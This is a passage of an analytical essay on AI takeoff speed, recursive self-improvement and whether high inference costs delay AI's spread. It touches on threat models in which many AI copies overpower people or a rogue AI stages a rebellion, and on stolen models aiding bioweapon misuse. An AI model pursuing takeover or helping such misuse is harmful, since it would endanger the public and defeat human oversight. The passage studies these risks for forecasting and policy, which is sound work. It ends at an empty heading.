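Yudkowsky expected a much sharper boundary between a self-improvement loop that fades and one that takes off. When Christiano wrote that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that was great at it, Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. After ten thousand generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the one before, but grow to about 22 billion if the factor is 1.001.

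A tiny difference in the returns parameter r matters little over the first few rounds. Ten doublings take about thirty months whether r is 0.999 or 1.001. The neutron figures diverge because a tiny difference multiplies over thousands of generations, while an AI might go from modest to overwhelming in ten or twenty doublings. Slightly crossing the boundary at r = 1 would therefore not cause an explosion overnight, though a large change in r, or a large jump in the share of research that AI does, might.

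Researchers have only a rough idea of r. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Their range covers everything from a loop that fades quickly to one faster than any in the table, so these probabilities mostly reflect how little is known about r.

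### Davidson's model of the whole takeoff

A software loop with AI doing all the research describes only the last part of a takeoff. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models the whole climb from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. He broke down effective compute, which he assumed would have to rise 10,000-fold, as

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

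He then added complications one at a time. In his simplest version, people improve AI with no help from AI. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, because companies can devote a rising share of the world's chips to a single training run. Once that share stops rising, growth slows to about two-and-a-half-fold a year. Growth averages a little over threefold a year, which closes the 10,000-fold gap in eight years.

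| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human effort only | 8 years |
| Human effort only, with more bottlenecks | about 12 years |
| With AI speeding up research and raising investment | about 5 years |
| Median after varying the uncertain assumptions | about 3 years |

The feedback from AI to research and investment therefore cuts the best-guess length of takeoff from about twelve years to five. The median is lower still, because the gap can't be as large as 10,000-fold if human-level AI is easy to build, and because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In the model, takeoff has a 10 per cent chance of lasting less than about ten months and a 10 per cent chance of lasting more than twelve and a half years.

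The model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, so it can't produce a jump in ability. The chance of a takeoff in under a year comes mainly from cases where the gap is small, AI already does much of the research, and companies cross the gap quickly by moving more chips into the largest training run. Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year, because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and human-level AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold. The table of doublings above is more cautious, since its initial doubling time of three months assumes software progress becomes only four times faster.

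Some of his assumptions now look too conservative. His model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, and he assumed that training it with the methods of 2020 would take about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. When he tried a figure 100,000 times lower, his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from about 25 to about 40 per cent. If AI is easier to build than he thought, as progress since 2023 suggests, the takeoff should be faster. But the model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting new systems to use.

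### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until recently the evidence for the loop was mostly anecdotal. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

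METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth.

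Outsiders can check the size of the acceleration better than they can check whether AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors.

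Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculated from this that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Adding 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same answer. They stress that this effect is much larger than that of making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If, for example, quadrupling researchers' productivity doubled the pace of progress with the same computing power, AI would have to make researchers 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

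Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary too much to confirm or refute that. In August the AI Futures Project cited a METR study that found AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole.

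The METR study greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The November update unanimously forecasts that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The same group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years, partly because it expected smaller speed-ups before full automation. As recently as August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had changed their dates only slightly.

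A forecast that moves this much in three months deserves some suspicion. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had less than a 4 per cent chance, so either the model or the observation could be wrong. If the acceleration is 1.4-fold and AI causes 80 per cent of it, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold.

The new dates don't depend entirely on the loop, however. Lifland and colleagues project an automated researcher by the end of 2027 just by extending the recent pace in a straight line. The loop matters more for how soon superintelligence follows. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at Anthropic's old rate of progress. If the pace has doubled and stays there, superintelligence arrives in two and a half years. If the pace has doubled and keeps doubling every six months, superintelligence arrives in about thirteen months.

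Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation. She works at METR but took no part in the study, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no strong diminishing returns. Both findings are evidence against an early slowdown, but they don't measure r.

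By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up research much if researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try and waiting for results.

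In an interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping researchers to design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own. His account is hard to reconcile with the October report, which explains progress in the same family of models differently. The October report deserves more weight, since it rests on an index and a count of code changes, and a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. AI's help may also have grown between the two accounts, or Kavukcuoglu may have counted kinds of help that had been speeding up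 research for years.

Christiano's current position is the strongest sign of how far opinion has moved. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. These views are compatible with his earlier argument for continuity. In 2021 he had already described successive doublings taking twelve, six and three months, a path that passes through every intermediate stage in twenty-one months.

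## The case that high early prices give society time

Even a sudden jump in what AI can do might change the world gradually if the new system cost too much for most people to use. Toby Ord developed this argument in his 2025 essay for Forethought. He began with reports in late 2024 that leading companies had trained models much larger than GPT-4 and gained little, possibly because they were running out of good text to train on. If further progress came mostly from longer reasoning instead, as with OpenAI's o1, the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace.

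Ord gave figures for this in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Training GPT-3 took roughly 100 times more computing power than training GPT-2, and GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more again. Ord supposes that AI needs two more such steps to transform the world, or 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. If companies get the same improvement from inference instead, he estimates that each use will cost about 10,000 times as much, so a system that would have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

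That estimate roughly agrees with Ord's rule of thumb that replacing a tenfold rise in pre-training takes 27 times more inference, once we count the higher cost of running a model with more pre-training. Companies usually split extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, so a tenfold rise makes the model, and the cost of each token, about 3.2 times larger. Relying on inference instead avoids that increase, so the net cost is only about 8.5 times higher. Over four tenfold rises, this compounds to about 5,200, which is close enough to 10,000 for such a rough argument.

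If human-level AI cost 10 cents an hour, companies would immediately try to move all kinds of jobs to it, and its developer could spend the profits on chips to run more copies. At $10,000 an hour, it might have little effect at first. Safety researchers could study the system, and political leaders could see what was coming. Ord suggests a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI at the United Nations General Assembly, which he thinks could be worth doing even at $1 million an hour, or $6 million in total. He expects the price to fall afterwards, with new groups of users joining at $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000 an hour. AI would then spread as it got cheaper, instead of all at once when training finished.

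However, spending more can only show what AI will be like a limited time ahead. Ord points out that developers can't simply make a model reason a million times longer, because it becomes incoherent unless they have trained it to stay on topic for that long. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that methods may change in the meantime, so an expensive model is a less reliable guide to cheap AI in four years than to cheap AI next year.

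### Copies at launch

A related worry is how many copies of a new model can start work on the day it is ready. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) warns that AI no cleverer than people could still overpower them by outnumbering them. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects fewer copies. He thinks a developer will be able to run millions with the resources that trained the model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

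By Ord's argument, this workforce would be smaller. If each task takes 100 times more computing, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so five million copies become 50,000. In a footnote to his later report for GovAI, he adds that one could instead think of the copies as 100 times slower. Amodei's copies would then work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The AIs do the same total amount of work each day in both cases.

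Ryan Kidd's *Scaling inference* (2025) drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's o3 model, which cost about $3,000 for a single puzzle at its highest setting. Kidd found Karnofsky's scenario much less plausible if the first human-level AIs are that expensive to run. He became less worried about AI that overwhelms people through numbers or speed, and slightly more worried about AI that is much cleverer. Wiblin similarly suggested that the world might at first have too little computing power to run enough copies of a rogue AI for a rebellion.

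A hundredfold cut in the number of AI copies is less reassuring if the original number is large enough. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would become several million, still more than ten times Google's workforce. One million of Amodei's copies would become 10,000, but if each still worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, together they would do the work of 100,000 to a million people.

AI also won't necessarily go through an expensive period just because the available chips can run fewer copies of it. Suppose a human-level AI would have cost 10 cents an hour, and longer reasoning makes it 100 times more expensive. The chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, but at $10 an hour the AI is still cheaper than most skilled workers. If reasoning makes it 10,000 times more expensive, it costs $1,000 an hour, and most employers will wait for the price to fall.

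### How long the expensive period lasts

The expensive period lasts ln(R) ÷ ln(f) years, where R is the launch cost divided by the price at which most users can afford the system, and f is the factor by which the price falls each year. If the affordable price is what a person would charge for the work, R is the ratio of the system's launch cost to that person's price.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to use for the job. Epoch estimates very roughly that the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

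If $500 is the affordable price, R is 100. The expensive period then lasts 2.9 years if prices fall 5-fold a year, 2.0 years at 10-fold, and 1.8 years at 13-fold, a rate somewhat faster than Epoch's range. The table gives the period in years for other launch costs, with the affordable price kept at $500.

| Launch cost | R | 5-fold annual fall | 10-fold | 13-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
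| $5,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $50,000 | 100 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| $500,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| $5 million | 10,000 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Raising the launch cost a hundredfold, from $50,000 to $5 million, only doubles the expensive period, and the extra time disappears if prices fall hundredfold a year instead of tenfold. Prices would fall that fast if AI research assistants doubled the pace of a tenfold annual decline. The research feedback loop could therefore halve the time that high prices provide.

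Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Ord never claimed that AI would stay expensive, and Epoch accepts that the hardest new tasks often need long reasoning and cost a lot at first. Epoch's main objection is that this high cost may not last. Most users would benefit if it soon disappeared, but society would have less time to prepare.

The affordable price is also a matter of judgement. If a software firm would charge $10,000 for the web interface, R is only 5, and the AI becomes competitive after a year if prices fall 5-fold annually, or after about eight months if they fall 10-fold. If the firm would charge $60,000, R is below one, so the AI is cheaper from launch and there is no expensive period, however slowly prices fall afterwards. Ord thought this would have been likely if pre-training had continued to drive progress, so his argument depends on longer reasoning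 pushing the launch cost above a human wage.

### Steps, rich buyers and scarce chips

The formula assumes that prices fall smoothly, but in practice they fall in steps, when a company releases a cheaper model or cuts the price of an old one. Small steps make little difference to the result. A tenfold annual fall is equivalent to halving the price about every three and a half months, which is close to what Ord describes.

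A large drop in price can make AI spread suddenly even when its capability hasn't changed. Suppose the price of having AI do a task stays at $50,000 for eighteen months, until a new model does it for $400. If the price had fallen smoothly, buyers willing to pay $5,000 would have started long before those willing to pay $500. Instead, they all start on the same day, and nobody gets to see what happens when a few thousand companies use the system before millions start using it.

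Prices might also stop falling. Ord warned that cost reductions will eventually reach a floor and that nobody knows where it is. If the $50,000 task gets ten times cheaper each year but can't go below $2,000, it never reaches $500, and it stays expensive until somebody finds a fundamentally better method. Wiblin replied that human brains use far less energy than AI models, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement. Ord agreed, but thought that improvement might take a breakthrough.

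Some buyers won't wait for prices to fall, because they compare the price with the value of a discovery rather than with a worker's wage. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that future models would cost more to run, but asked, "what cost would you pay for a new cancer drug?" His other examples, quoted in *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, were breakthrough batteries and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A drug company that expects to earn billions from a discovery could pay $50,000 for a task on the first day. If prices fall tenfold a year, a buyer willing to pay $5,000 waits one year and a buyer willing to pay $500 waits two.

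The number of rich buyers also affects whether companies sell very expensive models. Suppose a million people each pay $20 a month for AI, bringing in $20 million a month. If one in five would pay ten times as much for a better model, the expensive version would bring in $40 million. If only one in twenty would, it would bring in $10 million, and the company may prefer to use its computing power for something else. Ord thought either outcome was possible.

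The supply of chips limits AI use even when people can afford the price. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Capacity for running AI agents has recently grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, new hardware would take about three years to make up for a hundredfold cut in the number of AI copies that can run. If better models also reduced the computing needed for each task 5-fold a year, the number of copies would grow 23-fold a year and recover in about eighteen months.

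Until then, more people might want the system than the chips can serve, so companies would have to limit access or raise prices. That could keep a powerful AI out of general use for longer than the formula predicts. But somebody still decides who gets the scarce computing power, and the developer will often keep it for its own use.

### Developers can use their own models first

A developer pays for the chips and electricity its model uses, but it doesn't pay the retail price or have to wait for a public release. OpenAI showed this in September 2026, when its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each.

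OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it set the unfinished model to work on those still open. The group of AI agents that succeeded had about 10,000 working at once. It generated about 130 billion tokens and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, 88 hours after the first agents started.

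OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and the company does not intend to claim the prize. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. By the same calculation, the Navier–Stokes proof cost about $6.5 million. So the high price did not deter OpenAI. In the Axios article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention a commercial return and attributed the effort to curiosity about whether OpenAI's model could match a rumoured success by Anthropic's.

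The bill was large because OpenAI ran so many agents. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, the $6.5 million paid for 880,000 hours of work at about $7 an hour. This is a rough estimate, because the internal model may cost more or less to run than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's case still differs from Ord's picture of a single system that costs $10,000 an hour, because a company that can afford 10,000 agents for one famous problem could also use them on 10,000 ordinary ones.

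*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports a second case, in which Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models that the public could not use. Brown had asked in 2024 what people would pay for such a proof.

Ord had anticipated this in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said he was less concerned about rich customers than about a company, or its country's government, using a million times the normal inference on its own important work. AI research is an obvious use, since a developer can recover the cost through a better or cheaper next model. The developer then gets a head start while the system is too expensive for everyone else.

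That head start can still help the public if the developer reveals what its system can do. OpenAI published its proof three days after the agents found it, saying it wanted to inform the world about what to expect from upcoming models. This was something like Ord's United Nations demonstration, at a similar price. But OpenAI chose to publish, and another company could have kept such a proof secret. Ord therefore wants governments to require more transparency about the best internal models, since many existing rules apply only once a company releases a model.

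### When a few runs are enough

High prices also offer little protection if a few uses can change the world. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though its author isn't sure whether such thresholds exist. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests they do, at least in mathematics. A cancer drug discovered in one expensive run could help millions of patients, none of whom would need access to the AI.

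Ord concedes in a report for GovAI that longer reasoning might also increase some kinds of misuse. Someone who steals a model to get help with a biological weapon needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, and extra inference allows more models to reach that level.

Kidd is more optimistic about theft. He expects terrorists to struggle to pay for much output from an expensive stolen model, and thinks that even between states, the one with more chips and electricity could outcompete the other. His argument is most convincing for crimes that need many runs. At $3,000 a run, defrauding 100,000 people individually would cost $300 million, which no criminal would pay. But a plan that needed ten runs would cost $30,000, and it might also be hard to detect. Ord notes that one user with a million times the normal inference uses only as much computing power as a million ordinary users, which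 a large provider might not notice.

### Turning an expensive model into a cheap one

Ord himself raised what may be the most serious difficulty for his argument. Training a new model on the results of long reasoning, which is called distillation, can make the reasoning unnecessary. The developer can then let the new model reason at length, distil the results again, and keep going.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its neural network suggested moves by something like intuition, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The two together played better than the network alone. DeepMind had them play 25,000 games against themselves, trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, and repeated the process. After 36 hours the system had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72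 hours it beat that version 100 games to nil.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, running the network only once per move, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had cut the computation needed for professional play by a factor of thousands, but not the computation needed for the system's best play. By the standard rating formula, the version without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full system. If language models follow the same pattern, human-level AI could be cheap by the time superhuman AI exists, and only the superhuman system would be expensive at first.

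In a comment on Kidd's essay, Gwern argued that distillation undermines the idea of an expensive launch. In his view, much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to serve to customers, its developer has a reason not to release it. The developer can keep training and distilling until a better model costs only 100 times too much, then 10 times, and then no more than usual, so outsiders may never see the models in between.

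On this account, the expensive period still happens, but inside the company. Suppose a system costs 100 times the affordable price when first built, and the developer spends two years making it cheaper before releasing it. R starts at 100 for the developer, but everyone else first gets the system when R is 1. Researchers and governments outside the company get no time to prepare unless they know that the system exists. Ord similarly warned that heavy use of inference during training could lead to less regulation and a more abrupt shock.

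Distillation has limits, though. Ord noted in an October 2025 GovAI report that no laboratory was yet known to have repeated AlphaGo Zero's cycle successfully with language models, and he considered this a reason for doubt. Epoch AI counts distillation among the reasons prices fall so fast, but finds that heavily distilled models are more brittle and tend to look better on benchmarks than they are. A model may also be too small to have strong general abilities, however well its developer trains it.

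A game of Go also has a clear winner, so DeepMind always knew which games to learn from. It is much harder to tell whether a model that has reasoned for a week about a company's strategy has produced a better answer than one that reasoned for a minute. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can check many of the answers. Ord expects longer reasoning to help most in these same subjects. This is a problem for his argument, because high early prices may disappear soonest in the areas where long reasoning creates them.

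## Whether the most capable AI costs more than human labour at launch

High early prices delay the spread of AI only if the first system able to do a job costs more than the people doing it. For software work, the best evidence comes from METR's time-horizon tests, and two analyses of those tests reached opposite conclusions.

### Ord's hourly costs

METR's best-known graph shows that the length of task leading models can do is growing exponentially, but it doesn't show what each result cost. In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to work out those costs. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50 per cent time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon, which is measured in the time a human would take. If running a model on a task costs $20 and a software engineer would take two hours to do it, the model costs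 $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

METR's total bills couldn't answer the question, because METR keeps running each model until extra spending stops helping, and often goes well past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as the spending limit per task rises. Every point on the chart gives a rate:

hourly cost = spending limit per task ÷ time horizon at that limit

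The rate falls at first, because little can be finished on a tiny budget, and then rises as extra spending lengthens the horizon less and less. Ord calls the point with the lowest rate the sweet spot, where spending 1 per cent more makes the horizon 1 per cent longer. He puts the saturation point where the same gain takes 10 per cent more spending, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

Human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. At their most cost-effective, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour there, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, nearly three times the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its budget per task had to rise from about $10 to $240,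 roughly 25 times as much for tasks less than three times as long.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case practical uses of AI would fall further and further behind METR's headline trend. But he had only a few models to compare, and METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of the older o1, so their true costs might be several times lower. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he called his result only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

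Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. Those are the right models for judging what AI costs at launch, though Epoch AI objected to looking only at them.

### Bigger tasks or less efficient work

The cost of running an AI model can rise because it does larger tasks or because it does the same work less efficiently. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that people often confuse the two. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $3, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $24. A human engineer's cost would also rise eightfold, from $120 to $960, so both models would cost 2.5 per cent as much as the engineer. If the successor needed $480, it would cost 50 per cent as much, and a few more increases like that would make AI more expensive than people. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 probably let models do larger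 tasks without raising their cost relative to human labour, but its charts use invented data.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, which its author linked in the comments on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, compared the cost of AI and human labour. For each model, it used tasks that the model had completed and whose length was within about a quarter of the model's 50 per cent time horizon. On these tasks, current frontier models typically cost about 3 per cent as much as a human engineer, or $3.60 an hour against $120. The ratio showed no upward trend as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

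The reanalysis also tested whether progress depends on generous budgets. It estimated the longest task that each model had at least an even chance of completing within a spending limit. For example, if a model completes 80 per cent of tasks of a certain length, and five eighths of those successes are within the limit, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing such a task within the limit. The limits ranged from a quarter of human cost down to 1/32, which is $3.75 an hour for the same engineer. At every limit, the length of the longest task doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

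At that growth rate, a new capability probably wouldn't stay expensive for long. Even if a tight budget halved every model's time horizon, affordable AI would trail the headline trend by only one doubling, or about three months.

### Why the two estimates differ so much

According to the reanalysis, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by 9 to 64 times, compared with the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. This is because the spending limit has to cover the most expensive successes, including those on tasks much longer than the horizon.

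Suppose a model does most one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few four-hour tasks for $10 each. The long successes raise its estimated horizon to 1.6 hours, but only if the spending limit per task is at least $10. Ord's formula divides that $10 by 1.6 hours to give $6.25 an hour, although the model did the short tasks for $1 an hour and the long ones for $2.50. With real data the gap is often wider. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but needed a limit of more than $10 for its horizon to reach that range. The error also varies so much between models that it could create or hide a trend.

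However, the main figures in the reanalysis count only successful runs, and an employer also pays for failed ones. Models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Including failures noticeably raised costs for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend.

A rough calculation suggests that failures don't change the conclusion. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on half of all 90-minute tasks at $1.29 each, and each failure costs $10. One success then costs $11.29 on average, about 6 per cent of the $180 that an engineer would cost. The prices are also estimates, based on the assumption that half the tokens were input and half were output, because METR's data give only the total. The marketplace prices used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were double Anthropic's own. But even if the true costs were five times higher, a ratio of 3 per cent would rise only to 15 per cent.

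It is harder to know whether benchmark tasks resemble ordinary work. A commenter on *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* pointed out that a senior engineer spends much of a four-hour task working out what needs to be done, using knowledge of the software, its users and the company. An AI without that knowledge may try many wrong approaches, so its costs could grow faster than the length of the task. Nobody has measured this well, so the reanalysis is convincing about clearly specified software tasks but much less so about the rest of an engineer's job.

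### OpenAI's o3 and the $4,560 puzzle

The best-known example of an expensive first result comes from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and the foundation could pay someone about $5 to solve one.

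According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview version of o3 solved 75.7 per cent of the puzzles with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 87.5 per cent and used an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) gives the score and cost of a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

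| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | 5 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 0.004 |

On this test, AI cost 912 times as much as a human at launch, but it remained more expensive than a human for at most nineteen months. By the end of that period, a slightly better score cost less than 1/200,000 of the launch cost.

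The o3 prices are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the preview version. ARC Prize first put the six-attempt setting at about $20 per puzzle. Ord (2025) noted in April that the estimate had risen to $200, after people had assured him that the price would soon come down. ARC Prize later recalculated the estimate from the price of a newer OpenAI model and got $26. The $3,000 that worried Ryan Kidd was an early estimate for the highest setting.

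The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that it solved only 41 to 53 per cent of the puzzles. The public therefore saw the expensive result but could never buy the model that produced it, much as Gwern expected of models that cost too much to serve.

The large fall in price reflects the first system's wastefulness more than it reflects AI in general. OpenAI used roughly 172 times as much computing to raise the score by twelve percentage points. A year later, its GPT-5.2 cost only about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made far fewer attempts in parallel. Developers had also had years to prepare their models for this kind of puzzle.

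For problems whose answers a computer can easily check, *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* suggests that eight times the computing might let a model do tasks twice as long. The model's cost relative to a human's would then quadruple each time the task length doubled. If two-hour tasks cost 3 per cent of the human price, four-hour tasks would cost 12 per cent, eight-hour tasks 48 per cent and sixteen-hour tasks 192 per cent. A developer could therefore see early how a model handles sixteen-hour tasks by paying about twice the human price, which is roughly what Ord had in mind.

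### Prices in late 2026

A newer ARC test suggests that the best AI can still cost more than people at launch. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a total cost of about $18,800, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Human players received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed.

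At those rates, a game completed by a person costs about $18, so the money spent on Astra would have paid people to complete more than a thousand games. The test almost certainly contains far fewer. If it had 100 games, Astra would have cost $188 per game, more than ten times the human price. At ordinary wages the ratio would be even higher, because $115 for 90 minutes is generous pay for members of the public with no special skill.

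The same results show that longer reasoning doesn't always make AI more expensive. Astra's total bill was $23,457 with reasoning switched off and $17,332 at the maximum setting, where it also scored slightly higher, probably because reasoning helped it waste fewer moves. The surrounding software mattered even more. With a simpler program that kept only the notes Astra chose to write down, the maximum setting cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent.

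Rivals' models caught up quickly, but cheap models have not. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from Google and Anthropic with scores above 97 per cent by mid-November. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, scored 94.5 per cent on the old grid puzzles but only 5.8 per cent on the games.

AI prices are much lower relative to wages in programming. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, reported in September that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.41 per task on a test of building applications. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, scored 0.2 percentage points higher and cost $17.59. At $120 an hour, $17.59 buys less than nine minutes of an engineer's time, and $0.41 buys about twelve seconds. On a test of moving code from one system to another, DeepSeek's model cost under $1 per task, while GLM 5.3 cost $24.91 and scored slightly lower. Models of nearly equal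 ability can therefore differ 25- to 40-fold in cost, so one model's high price is weak evidence that the ability has to be expensive.

The price gap per token is even wider. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million tokens at the public price used for the $15 million estimate of OpenAI's work on the Clay prize problems. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (Willison, 2026) gives DeepSeek's price as $0.27 per million output tokens. An engineer's hourly wage of $120 would buy 2.4 million tokens from Astra or more than 440 million from DeepSeek's model. Astra costs more than the engineer only when it needs over 2.4 million tokens to do an hour of the engineer's work. The o3 preview used more than twenty times that many tokens on a single puzzle.

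### Failed attempts and human checking

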